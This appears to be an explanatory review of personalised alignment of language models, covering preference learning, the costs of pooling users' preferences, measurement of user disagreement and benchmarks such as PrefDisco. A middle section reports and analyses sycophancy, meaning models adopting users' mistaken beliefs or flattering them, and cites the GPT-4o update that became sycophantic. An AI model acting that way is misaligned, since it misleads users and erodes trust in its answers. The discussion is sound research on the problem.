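# Personalised alignment: fitting a language model to an individual user, and testing whether it worked

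## What it means to align a model to one person

Personalised alignment means adapting a language model's behaviour to one identified person. Alignment here is the stage of training that makes a model's answers fit what people want from it. After its first training, on a very large body of text, a language model can continue almost any passage but has no settled tendency to be helpful, polite or brief. Developers add such tendencies by collecting people's judgments of its answers and training the model on them. They usually pool everybody's judgments, which produces one model with the same habits for all users. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, a survey from Stanford University, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead describe personalisation as aiming at a single individual's preferences, in content as well as style.

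Ordinary training assumes a reward r(x, y), a number that rates answer y as a reply to prompt x. In *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025) add the user, u, as a third input. The aim is then to find the behaviour that earns the highest average reward r(x, y, u) for each user separately.

### How people's choices train a model

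The raw material is the preference pair: two answers to the same prompt, with a record of which one a given person chose. Developers like pairs because most people can pick the better of two answers more easily than they can write a good one. A reward model turns the choices into scores. It is usually a language model with an extra layer that puts out a single number, and the Bradley–Terry formula links its scores to people's choices:

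P(a over b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The probability that a person picks answer a depends only on the gap between the two scores. It is 50% if the scores are equal, about 73% if a scores 1 higher, and about 95% if a scores 3 higher. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs.

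In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty with strength β keeps the language model close to its starting point. Without it, the language model would drift towards answers unlike those the reward model learned from, whose scores are unreliable.

In 2023 a shortcut appeared. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from a known result about the penalised problem: the best possible model takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Solved for r, that equation gives the reward as β times the log of the ratio between the new model's probability and the old one's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry compares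 two answers to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that needs no separate reward model:

−log σ( β log [π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)] )

Here π is the model in training and π₀ is the model it started from. Each step of direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, and the step is larger when the model ranks the rejected answer higher. DPO matched or beat the reinforcement-learning method on summaries and single-turn dialogue in tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, which are small by today's standards.

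### What pooling loses

Neither formula has a place for the person who made the choice. Suppose Anna picks the shorter of two answers 80% of the time and Ben picks the longer one 80% of the time. The reward gap between short and long answers is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, for Anna and about −1.39 for Ben. If a developer pools their choices in equal amounts, short answers win 50% of the comparisons, as they would if both users chose at random, and the gap that fits the data is zero. The pooled model, meaning a model trained on everyone's preferences together with no information about who is asking, has in effect learned that length doesn't matter, which is false for both users.

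Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) proved the general case in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*. For any pair of answers in the training data, an ideally fitted pooled reward model returns the share of choices that went to each. The result also covers DPO, which fits the same reward implicitly. They also proved that the smaller group always gets the worse fit, and that its fit worsens as the larger group grows. Suppose that six users in ten resemble Anna, who picks the short answer 80% of the time, and four resemble Ben, who picks it 20% of the time. Short answers now win 56% of the time (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2), so the pooled estimate is 24 percentage points too low for users like Anna and 36 points too high for users like Ben.

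Optimisation then amplifies this slight preference. A 56% share corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.24, but the best model under the penalty multiplies the odds of a short answer by e^(0.24/β). With β at 0.1 that is a factor of about 11, so a model that started at even odds gives the short answer roughly 92% of the time, to both Annas and Bens. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) describes the same outcome for a pool in which 60% of raters like directness and 40% want caveats, where training on the average produces directness for everybody.

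Pooling also discards how much a choice matters to the person who makes it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but doesn't reach the reward model, the most obvious example being the rater's identity. They proved that preference learning with hidden context ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by how often they win against the alternatives. They describe a hypothetical college admissions chatbot whose customers come mostly from well-off families. Most of these customers would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that omitting the grant benefits each of 80 richer students by 1 point and harms each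 of 20 poorer students by 10 points. The omission wins 80% of the comparisons, even though it leaves the group 120 points worse off.

Pooling can still make sense for some preferences. Li and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that users have uniform preferences on matters such as factual accuracy and safety. A developer has to find out from data whether real users differ as sharply as Anna and Ben, and whether serving those differences is worthwhile.

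### One person, a group, or everyone at once

A developer could improve on a model fitted to everyone's pooled feedback by fitting groups instead of individuals, with one model (or one set of instructions) per country, age band or profession. One user rarely gives enough feedback to learn from, as Xie and colleagues point out, and feedback from people with similar tastes can fill the gap. But a group label can be weak evidence about a person. If Anna and Ben are both 35-year-old nurses, a model for 35-year-old nurses still pools their preferences, even where they differ. Writing labels into the prompt adds another risk, because a model told a user's race or gender may answer with a stereotype, as Ziems and colleagues warn.

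Pluralistic alignment aims to build models that can represent many values and viewpoints. Ziems and colleagues describe three forms of it. An Overton-pluralist model, named after the window of opinions that the mainstream finds acceptable, gives every user all the reasonable views on a question. A distributional model matches the population, so an opinion held by 70% of people appears in 70% of its answers. A steerable model adopts whichever perspective it is steered towards, and personalisation is the special case in which one user's preferences determine that perspective. If Anna and Ben differ only in the length of answer they prefer, the Overton model would give each of them both a short and a long answer, the distributional model would give each the right length about half the time, and only the steerable model would regularly give both the length they prefer. On a contested political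 question, this ranking might well reverse, because a user who hears only views they already hold is badly served. Ziems and colleagues count personal echo chambers among the risks of steering a model to an individual.

Work on individuals grew out of attempts to break the single reward into parts. In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) trained a separate model for each of six preferences in three opposed pairs (pitched at a schoolchild or at a doctoral student, concise or exhaustive, friendly or unfriendly), then averaged the parameters of the models that suited a given user. Six rounds of training covered eight combinations, but only of preferences the researchers had listed. A few months later, Li and colleagues replaced the list with an embedding for each user, a set of numbers learned from that user's own choices and added to a set shared by all users. They tried the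 method on conversation data from 1,500 people. By spring 2025 there was enough work for two surveys within weeks of each other, one by Xie and colleagues and the other, *A Survey on Personalized Alignment*, by Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025). The latter compared established applications of search, advertising and general alignment, but could not name a mature product for personalised alignment. In 2026, Ziems and colleagues described product features that store memories about each user as one way people already tailor a model to themselves.

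### What there is to adapt

Suppose two people, Anna and Ben, ask a chatbot whether to fix the interest rate on a mortgage. The simplest thing to adapt is the form of the reply, meaning its length, tone and layout. Anna gets four lines and Ben gets two pages with headings. Neither is worse off as long as Anna's four lines include whatever would change her decision.

The priorities behind the advice can vary as well. Someone who cares most about security should hear early on about protection against rising rates, while someone who prizes freedom will want to know the charge for leaving the deal. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) studied this kind of adaptation in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*. They described users by Schwartz value profiles, a psychological measure of how much weight a person gives to each of a set of basic values, and wrote 1,501 scenarios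 in which values conflict. They tested 152 profiles from a nationally representative survey. Their system selects the user's values that are relevant to the question and steers the answer by those alone. This worked better than using demographic labels or putting the whole profile in the prompt, so the gain came from selecting the relevant values, not from the amount of information about the user.

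A third candidate is the path of explanation and reasoning. Two readers can reach the same conclusion about the mortgage, one through a formula and the other through a year of sample payments. Gârbacea notes that experts want precise terms and little background, while novices need a link to something familiar. But changing the path can also change what the reader learns. In an illustration by Guan and colleagues, a bioethicist who asks about gene editing gets efficacy figures, off-target effects and the implications of altering the human germline, while a member of the public gets a comparison to a "smart eraser" that corrects a recipe. Both answers leave room for doubt about safety, but only the bioethicist's mentions the germline, which a lay reader might have cared about most.

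Finally, a model makes claims about the world, such as what the bank charges for early repayment, whether a drug works, or what 18 minus 12 is. If it gives two users contradictory answers to the same factual question, at least one answer is wrong. Personalising these answers can turn into sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or mirroring a user when the case calls for correction or an independent view.

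Researchers define sycophancy in different ways. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits Sharma and colleagues with the popular definition, a model's tendency to match a user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates agreement from praise. If a user believes that 18 − 12 = 5, a model that repeats the 5 is showing sycophantic agreement, and one that tells the user "You are fantastic" is showing sycophantic praise, whatever sum it then gives. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) call a response sycophantic only if the user gives some cue, such as a belief or a view of themselves, the model shifts towards it, and the answer loses accuracy, scrutiny or needed correction as a result. A friendly tone or a change of style does not qualify by itself. By that standard, Anna's short answers are not sycophantic, but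 an answer that adopts her mistaken idea of how mortgages work is, even if it is otherwise excellent.

A model fitted to one person can easily learn to agree with them, because a preference pair records what the person chose but not why. If Ben reliably picks answers that endorse his theory of interest rates, a reward model fitted to him will score endorsement highly, just as it learns his preference about length. In data pooled from many users, people with the opposite theory would partly offset his choices. But a model trained on pooled data can also learn to reward agreement if most people favour whichever answer sides with them. In April 2025 an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model excessively sycophantic. *SpecEval* (2025) recounts that OpenAI traced the change partly to an added reward signal from ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

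OpenAI's Model Spec is a public statement of how its models should behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) sets the limit at the factual part of an answer, which should stay the same however the user phrases the question. The model may chat about matters of taste and respect the user's preferences, and on most moral questions it should lay out the main views without taking a side. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update in August 2026 clarified what models should do with false or unsupported premises.

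Some questions are harder to classify. Guan and colleagues imagine a non-religious person and a Christian each asking what happens after death, and present a different answer to each as honest. The first describes the end of brain activity. The second sets out what scripture teaches and cites a promise of Jesus from the Gospel of John. That would be accurate as a report of Christian belief, whoever asked. But the answer is worded as a believer would put it, describing the promise as "offering us hope and peace in this divine assurance". If a reader takes this as an endorsement, the answer makes a claim about the world to the Christian that the non-religious person's answer leaves out.

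## Deciding whether there is anything to personalise

Before adapting a model, a developer can use two measures to check whether real users differ as Anna and Ben do. The disagreement rate is the share of answer pairs on which different users make different choices. Self-consistency is how often a user makes the same choice when shown the same pair again. If users rarely disagree, a pooled model already suits them. If they disagree but are also inconsistent individually, much of the disagreement may be chance, and a model fitted to one person would learn that person's slips.

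*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) combines the two measures into a single measure, the room for personalisation. This is the gap between how well a pooled model predicts a user's choices and how well the best possible model could, given the user's own inconsistency.

### Working out the room

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pooled model predicts 67% of a user's choices, and that the user repeats 80% of those choices in a retest. The 13-point difference understates how much personalisation could improve prediction, because a slip in either of the user's two choices can break the match in a retest, while a fixed prediction is compared with only one choice.

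Let p be the probability that the user picks the answer they usually favour, and assume that it is the same for every pair. The two choices match if both go to the favourite or both go against it:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.80, so p = ½ (1 + √(2 × 0.80 − 1)) ≈ 0.89

A model that always picks the favourite is right about 89% of the time, and no model can do better because the remaining errors are due to chance. This leaves about 22 points of room for improvement.

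Real pairs vary in difficulty, however. Suppose instead that the user is certain about 60% of the pairs and tosses a coin on the other 40%. Retest agreement is again 80% (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5), but now the best possible model is right only 80% of the time, which leaves 13 points of room. These two cases are the extremes, so with retest agreement of 80%, the ceiling on prediction lies between 80% and 89%. The retest figure is the lowest value the ceiling can take.

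The calculation assumes that the two choices are independent. A user who remembers their first choice will look more consistent than they are, and one whose taste has changed since then will look less consistent. Small samples also make the result less precise. With 100 repeated pairs, a figure of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way.

Retests of this kind are rare. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat 75 choices after three days, with their earlier choices hidden, and they picked the same answer 68.0% of the time. Agreement was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better, not far above the 50% expected by chance. By the formula above, 68% agreement puts the ceiling between 68% and 80%, though with so few repeats the margin of error is about 11 points. The pairs were also chosen for their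 substantial differences, so people may be less consistent on ordinary ones.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 people two years after they had first rated chatbot answers. Each participant talked to four models, then both rated and ranked the conversations. The model with the highest rating also ranked first 68.8% of the time, where chance would give about 25%. People's favourites therefore sometimes changed with the way the researchers asked, even within one sitting. Yet 92% of participants agreed that the description of their ideal AI they had written two years earlier still held. Agreeing with one's own old statement is easy, but the contrast suggests that people's general wishes are steadier than their choices between particular answers.

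### What three common datasets can show

Dong and colleagues measured disagreement in three datasets used to test personalisation. P-SOUPS comes from the *Personalized Soups* project and has simulated users with opposed preferences. TL;DR contains human judgments of summaries of Reddit posts, and Dong and colleagues kept only the five most active annotators. In PersonalLLM, eight existing reward models stand in for people.

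| Dataset | Users | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs where at least 30% of users dissent | How often each user matches the majority | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated | 100% | 98% | 51–59% | Perfect by construction |
| TL;DR | 5 human | 49% | 27% | 81–87% | Unknown |
| PersonalLLM | 8 simulated | 87% | 16% | 33–93% | Perfect by construction |

In P-SOUPS, the majority's choice predicts any one user's choice little better than chance, so a perfect model could beat it by 41 to 49 points. Any method that can tell the users apart should do well here. A method that fails has a serious fault, but success is weak evidence that it would work for real people, who seldom hold opposite views on everything.

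TL;DR has the reverse problem. The majority preference already matches each annotator's at least 81% of the time, so personalisation could add at most 13 to 19 points, and less if the annotators are inconsistent. A method that shows no gain on TL;DR may still be good.

Even the 49% disagreement in TL;DR need not come from differences in taste. Suppose five annotators with identical tastes judge every pair. On 40% of the pairs, the summaries are so close that each annotator picks at random, and on the rest each picks the better summary 95% of the time (both figures are invented). These five would show some disagreement on 51% of pairs and strong disagreement on 26%, and each would match the majority about 85% of the time, which is almost exactly the pattern in the real data. The real annotators may well have different tastes, but nobody can tell without repeated judgments.

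PersonalLLM's 87% is also easy to misread, because on most of those pairs only one or two of the eight users dissented. Most of the disagreement comes from one user, who matched the majority on 33% of all pairs and dissented on the other 67%. Personalisation could improve on the majority choice by up to 7 points for the most typical user and up to 67 for this one. A test on PersonalLLM should therefore report each user's result separately, because an average would hide the user with the most to gain.

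When Dong and colleagues compared personalised methods with a pooled reward model on three datasets, the gains were largest on P-SOUPS and smallest on TL;DR, in line with how much room each dataset leaves for personalisation. But none of the datasets can be used to measure that room for a real person, because two have no human users and the third has no retest data.

### Whether users would rank models differently

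Chatbot Arena offers real choices on a much larger scale. Visitors to the website compare answers from two models and vote for one. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked the models separately for each of the 115 visitors who had cast at least 25 votes, out of 13,383 visitors in the public data. They then compared each visitor's ranking with the aggregate ranking, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

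Gârbacea and colleagues ranked the models for each user in two ways. The first used Elo, a rating system from chess, in which every model starts at 1,000 points and each vote moves the winner up and the loser down by at most 32. The average correlation between a user's Elo ranking and the aggregate ranking was 0.43 (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.48). The second used Bradley–Terry scores, which are fitted to all of a user's votes at once. With these, the average correlation was 0.04 (−0.01 to 0.10), and 57% of users had a correlation below 0.1. The researchers conclude that the aggregate ranking fails most users and is "actively misleading" for some.

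The gap between 0.43 and 0.04 is a reason for caution, because both figures describe the same people and the same votes. Gârbacea and colleagues think that Bradley–Terry picks up individual taste more sensitively, but a shortage of votes would explain the gap at least as well. The average user submitted 59 queries, and with 20 models to rank, each model appears in only about six comparisons. A model that a user prefers half the time will, by chance, lose at least four out of six about a third of the time. Bradley–Terry scores reflect these chance results in full, and a model that happens to win all its comparisons gets a score with no upper limit, whereas Elo limits how much any one vote can change a score.

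For comparison, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* that a stable ranking takes 3,000 to 5,000 votes. Gârbacea and colleagues tested whether their correlations differed from zero. A more informative test would simulate 115 users with identical tastes and as few votes as the real users, and measure how much their rankings differ by chance.

There is better evidence that some of the differences are systematic. Gârbacea and colleagues trained a model to predict a person's ranking from the topics they ask about and the way they write. On 18 people left out of training, its error was lower than the average ranking's by 35% for Elo and 12% for Bradley–Terry. They chose the model's design by its error on those same 18 people, which biases the result in the model's favour. A bigger problem is that topic and writing style are both visible in the prompt.

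Suppose Anna mostly asks for database queries and Ben mostly asks for poems. Their votes will favour different models even if they would agree about every pair of answers. Frick and colleagues tested how much the prompt matters by training a language model on up to 1.5 million Chatbot Arena votes to rank models for each prompt, with no information about the voter. On 41,507 further votes, its advantage over the aggregate ranking was several times the aggregate ranking's advantage over a coin toss. A pooled reward model also takes the prompt as input, so it can learn to favour different kinds of answer for Anna's queries and Ben's poems without any information about either user.

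### Whether a recorded choice is a preference

Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that the same thing happens when people judge chatbot answers. The paper sorts people's responses into four kinds. A non-attitude is a response with no preference behind it. A constructed preference is one the person forms on the spot from whatever seems relevant, and it may differ next time. A measurement artefact comes from a fault in the task, such as a confusing question. A genuine preference stays the same when the question is reworded or asked on another day.

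They looked for inconsistency in two datasets of ratings on a scale of about 100 points. PRISM contains the original ratings from the people whom Kirk and colleagues later brought back, and PluriHarms contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful various prompts were. They found cases where one person had rated two very similar items, and counted a difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent. That happened in 19.9% of cases in PRISM and 35.7% in PluriHarms.

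In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, the same person had given different ratings to an identical answer to an identical prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of these as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One person had rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Because all 44 cases came from the inconsistent ones, they don't show that most ratings reflect no real preference. Ratings also change more easily than choices, since someone who rates an answer 87 one day and 54 the next may still prefer it to the alternative both times.

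Removing the more inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms flipped the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of the prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. Inconsistency therefore did not cancel out in the pool the way random error would.

The consistent annotators were not necessarily right. A person who rates nearly everything close to 100 will look very consistent, because their ratings have little room to vary, and will also push the average up. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model. They also point out that a retest cannot detect people who consistently read the question in different ways. If Anna takes "helpful" to mean brief and Ben takes it to mean thorough, both will pass. Ghafouri and colleagues would clarify the question,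 but a developer who wants to personalise might want the model to learn each person's reading.

Mistaking slips or random choices for preferences is a greater danger in personalisation than in pooled training, where the slips of many people can at least partly cancel. A model fitted to one person has only that person's choices to learn from, so if Anna picked at random between two greetings, the model may treat her pick as a preference.

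### What a population of users must look like

Suppose that users do have stable preferences. A system that learns about many people at once still has to work out which features of an answer matter, as well as how much each person cares about them. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, set out to prove when this is possible. In the notation used earlier, Kang assumes that the reward has the form

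r(x, y, u) = w(u) · f(x, y)

Here f(x, y) is a list of features of the answer, such as its length or warmth. The system has to discover these features, and they are the same for all users. The list w(u) holds the weight user u gives to each feature, and the dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results.

The theorem concerns regret, the reward that users lose when the system's top answer is not their best one. Kang's condition, user diversity, is that the users' weights together cover every direction in which a mistake about the features could change the best answer. Weights that span all the features meet this condition, though it can also be met without spanning them all. If the condition holds, a simple learner that refits its model after each choice and favours the highest-scoring answers has a total regret that never exceeds a fixed limit, however long it runs.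 If it fails, then for every learner in a broad class there is some possible set of true preferences under which regret grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds.

The proof of sufficiency assumes that each user has a single best answer to each prompt, which beats the others by at least a fixed margin. With diverse users, any model that recommends wrong answers also predicts people's choices measurably worse than the true model does. As data accumulate, the probability that such a model still fits best shrinks exponentially, so the total regret from all future rounds is finite. To prove necessity, Kang constructs two possible true models that produce almost the same choices but recommend different answers. Telling them apart takes continued trial and error, which adds regret.

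The fixed margin is hard to reconcile with the second half of the proof. If two possible truths give every answer nearly the same score, and the best answer leads by a fixed margin in both, they should recommend the same answer, so it is difficult to see how the pair that Kang needs could exist. The companion theorem for learning from a fixed dataset also suggests that the diversity condition may not be necessary, since it reaches its conclusion from the general assumptions alone. The claim that the condition is sufficient looks safer than the claim that it is necessary.

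Even the safe half isn't enough for a developer to decide whether personalisation is worthwhile. Diversity in Kang's sense depends on whether users' tastes together cover the features in which answers vary, rather than on how much users disagree. If answers vary in only one feature, people with identical tastes satisfy the condition, although a pooled model would suit them all. Anna and Ben disagree strongly about length, but if they care about nothing else, the system can't learn from their choices about warmth or detail, which a third user might value. The theorem also assumes a fixed set of users, choices that exactly follow a Bradley–Terry-type formula, and a learner that always finds the best-fitting model. Kang's evidence is a simulation with 10 users and 10 features over 400,000 rounds, or about 40,000 choices per user, whereas the average user in the Chatbot Arena study made 59 queries.

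### The dispute over individual and aggregated preferences

In a position paper arguing for alignment to individual preferences, Gârbacea claims that no way of pooling people's preferences is neutral. Gârbacea cites Arrow's impossibility theorem (1950), which proves that no voting rule can combine people's rankings into a collective ranking while meeting a short list of reasonable conditions. The paper uses the theorem only as motivation, because it concerns rankings and a reward model works with scores. Its practical claim is that personalisation would benefit users with unusual tastes without making anyone else worse off.

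One objection to personalisation is that pooled models already satisfy hundreds of millions of people. Gârbacea answers that these users have never tried the alternative, and that high average satisfaction can hide people whom the model serves badly. Another objection is that preferences are too unstable to learn. The reply is that some are steadier than others. A person's expertise and preferred communication style change slowly, while their urgency or appetite for risk depends on the situation. A good system would treat these two kinds differently, so instability is a reason to model people's preferences better.

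The strongest reply is that, although people differ, much of the apparent difference is either noise or already explained by the prompt. A model can't predict the noise, however much it knows about the user. Kirk and colleagues note that people with different preferences tend to ask different things, so a pooled model can adapt to them from the prompt without knowing who they are. They suggest this as one possible reason why personalised training gained so little over pooled training in their experiment.

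This reply is convincing about averages, and it fits the evidence from Chatbot Arena better than the claim that most people's rankings are unrelated to the aggregate. But some of what looks like noise may be context that nobody recorded. If Anna wants a short answer when she is in a hurry and a long one at weekends, she will look inconsistent on a retest, yet a model given the circumstances could predict both choices. The room for improvement through personalisation can also be small on average but large for a few people, like the PersonalLLM user for whom the majority's choice is wrong two times out of three.

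A developer can test both points on their own users by giving many people the same prompts and response pairs, repeating some of the pairs a few days later, and recording the circumstances each time. The pooled model should receive the prompt as input, so that effects of the prompt aren't attributed to personalisation. If each person has only a few repeats, the developer will have to estimate self-consistency for groups of users first, then collect more data from the users whom the pooled model predicts worst.

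## Adapting to how a person thinks: cognitive styles and reasoning habits

A developer who finds lasting differences between users still has to work out what causes them. A user may pick short answers because she dislikes reading, already knows the subject, or prefers to try something first and look up the details later. Only the last reason reflects cognitive style, a person's habitual way of taking in information, reasoning and deciding.

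Cognitive style is different from ability. Two people may be equally good at choosing a mortgage but reason differently. Expertise is knowledge of a particular subject, and it grows with study. Ben might know a lot about loans and very little about nutrition, but read everything he can find before deciding about either. Personality is broader than style because it includes how people feel and how they treat others. Taste is what a person enjoys, such as a joke at the start of an answer, whether or not it suits the way they reason.

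These distinctions matter in practice. If Ben can't follow an explanation of compound interest because nobody has taught him percentages, he needs that missing lesson, and reordering the same material won't help. But most measures of style also pick up things other than style.

### How researchers measure style

Need for cognition is a person's inclination to do demanding thinking when nobody requires it. The standard questionnaire has 18 items. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) used the four items most closely related to the underlying trait, and classed scores below the median as low and the rest as high. They call need for cognition a personality trait. It concerns motivation, so a person can enjoy hard thinking without being good at it. A related measure, need for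 cognitive closure, captures the urge to settle a question quickly and end uncertainty. Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026) point out in *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?* that the two are not opposite ends of one scale.

The cognitive reflection test consists of questions whose obvious answers are wrong. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the pair would cost $1.20, so the right answer is 5 cents. Researchers treat a high score as a sign that a person habitually checks first impressions, though it also partly reflects ability because the questions require arithmetic. Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021) used the test in *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, a study of how customers like firms to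 explain automated decisions. People with higher scores had a stronger preference for specific reasons, such as the individual websites that led to an advert, over general ones, such as an interest in sport.

Software researchers use the Gender Inclusiveness Magnifier (GenderMag), a method for finding features of a product that suit some users better than others. It covers five problem-solving styles:

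- learning by following a process or by tinkering
- lower or higher confidence with technology
- aversion to risk or tolerance of it
- gathering information comprehensively or acting on the first promising piece
- using technology to complete a task or for enjoyment

In *An LLM's Attempts to Adapt to Diverse Software Engineers' Problem-Solving Styles*, Anderson, Piorkowski and colleagues (2025) gave engineers a questionnaire on all five problem-solving styles and split the scores for each style at the median. Two of these, confidence and attitude to risk, are arguably not cognitive styles in the narrow sense, but they affect how people tackle a problem.

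Splitting at the median is simple, but it makes each label depend on who else took part. The same engineer could be labelled risk-averse in one company and risk-tolerant in another. The split also gives two people with almost identical scores different labels if the median falls between them, so a system that adapts to the label would treat them as opposites.

### Finding out what matters to a user

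Even an accurate style label doesn't determine what a person wants from a particular answer. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can find this out by asking. It starts from ten existing sets of questions with checkable answers, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine, logic and everyday social situations. A language model plays the user, who is one of 100 invented people, each with a personality, a background and a level of expertise.

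For each pairing of person and question, the benchmark selects the relevant attributes from a pool of 20 to 25, such as technical vocabulary, analogies or empathy. Each selected attribute has a value, which is what the user wants (little jargon, for example), and a weight, which is how much they care about it. The weights add up to 1. Values and weights can both change with the situation. For example, someone revising for a medical exam may want technical terms that would be unhelpful in an emergency.

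The model under test sees only the question. At each turn it either asks the user something or gives its final answer, with a limit of five turns. The simulated user replies truthfully but volunteers nothing. A language model then grades the answer from 1 to 5 on each relevant attribute, and the overall score is the weighted sum of the grades:

PrefAlign = Σ wⱼ gⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of attribute j and gⱼ is the answer's grade on it. PrefDisco checks separately whether the answer is correct, because a wrong answer is a failure even if it suits the user well.

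Suppose Anna asks a language model why her doctor has halved the dose of a medicine. She cares mostly about plain language, and a little about examples and reassurance. The model asks her only about examples, then gives her one full of technical terms. The weights and grades below are invented.

| Attribute | Weight | Generic answer | Answer after one question | Answer with the full profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
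| Plain language | 0.6 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Worked example | 0.2 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Reassurance | 0.2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| **PrefAlign** | | **3.0** | **2.8** | **4.6** |

The example earns full marks, but the answer is now harder to read, and readability matters most to Anna, so the score falls from 3.0 to 2.8. To compare models, Li and colleagues express the change as a percentage of the improvement possible with the full profile: 100 × (2.8 − 3.0) / (4.6 − 3.0) = −12.5. On this scale, 0 means asking made no difference, and 100 means the model did as well as it does with the full profile.

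Li and colleagues tested 21 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on all ten sets of questions. In 61 of the 210 combinations of model and question set (29.0%), the answers the model gave after asking users questions suited them less well than its generic answers. The paper describes this as 29.0% of attempts, but each of the 210 scores summarises many conversations, so the share of individual answers that got worse could differ. No combination closed more than about 40% of the gap between a generic answer and a fully informed one. Five models, including o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, improved on all ten question sets.

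The models asked few questions, averaging 1.42 by one of the paper's figures and 1.48 by another. Conversations with more questions tended to end in better-aligned answers (a correlation of 0.45). But when Li and colleagues made models ask a fixed number of questions, alignment improved in social reasoning and got worse in mathematics and science.

Adapting to the user also reduced accuracy. The models answered 65.2% of questions correctly with no information about the user, 61.8% with the full profile and 60.1% when they had to ask. Accuracy fell by 3.5% in mathematics and rose by 3.1% in social reasoning. The largest loss, 12.1%, was on the AIME, a mathematics competition. Li and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning on mathematics trains models to rely on a narrow range of solutions, so a model does worse when it has to avoid calculus for a novice. A simpler possibility is that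 any long list of extra instructions reduces accuracy. Researchers could test this by giving the model an equally long list of instructions unrelated to the user.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones may lose less accuracy. But newer models did not always adapt better, as Claude 3 Opus outscored the later Claude Sonnet 4 on nine of the ten question sets. The benchmark's choice of relevant attributes is another weakness, besides its simulated users. Its choices matched the majority view of three human annotators 61.5% of the time, on a sample where guessing would score 50%. A model may therefore lose marks for ignoring something a real person wouldn't care about.

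### Whether the reasoning changes or only the wording

Li and colleagues want models to adapt their reasoning, but PrefAlign measures only the final text. A model can score well on jargon or empathy by solving the problem in its usual way and rewording the result. The lower accuracy in mathematics is indirect evidence that the solutions may have changed too.

Removing parts of a system can help separate content from wording. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive-Level Adaptive Generation via Capability-Aware Retrieval and Style Adaptation*, did this with their Cognitive-Level Alignment Framework (CLAF), which answers questions at a basic, intermediate or advanced level. These correspond roughly to primary school, secondary school and university, so they describe knowledge and ability more than style.

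CLAF first retrieves facts from a map of concepts, leaving out any above the user's level. It then writes the answer with a model tuned by DPO on 593 questions, each with a separate answer for each level. As the model writes, CLAF steers it towards words connected with the retrieved facts.

Another language model judged whether each answer matched the intended level. CLAF, built on the small open model Llama 3.1 8B, had an average match of 89.3%. The same base model reached 49.4% with sample answers in its prompt and 80.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. The table shows the results when Wang and colleagues removed each part of CLAF.

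| Version | Basic answers that match | Advanced answers that match |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 90.8% | 90.9% |
| Without steering towards retrieved facts | 90.0% | 90.2% |
| Without retrieval | 84.8% | 78.8% |
| Without style tuning | 57.2% | 59.1% |

Style tuning therefore made much more difference than the choice of facts. But the judge may have relied on vocabulary and sentence length, which would exaggerate the importance of wording. GPT-4o reached 88.7% with only sample answers in its prompt, so a developer with a strong model may not need the rest of the system.

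Wang and colleagues also asked three primary-school pupils and three graduate students to choose between answers from CLAF, GPT-4o and the fine-tuned model. The pupils picked CLAF's answer 53% of the time and the graduate students 60%. Three people are too few to represent either group, and their choices don't measure how much they understood.

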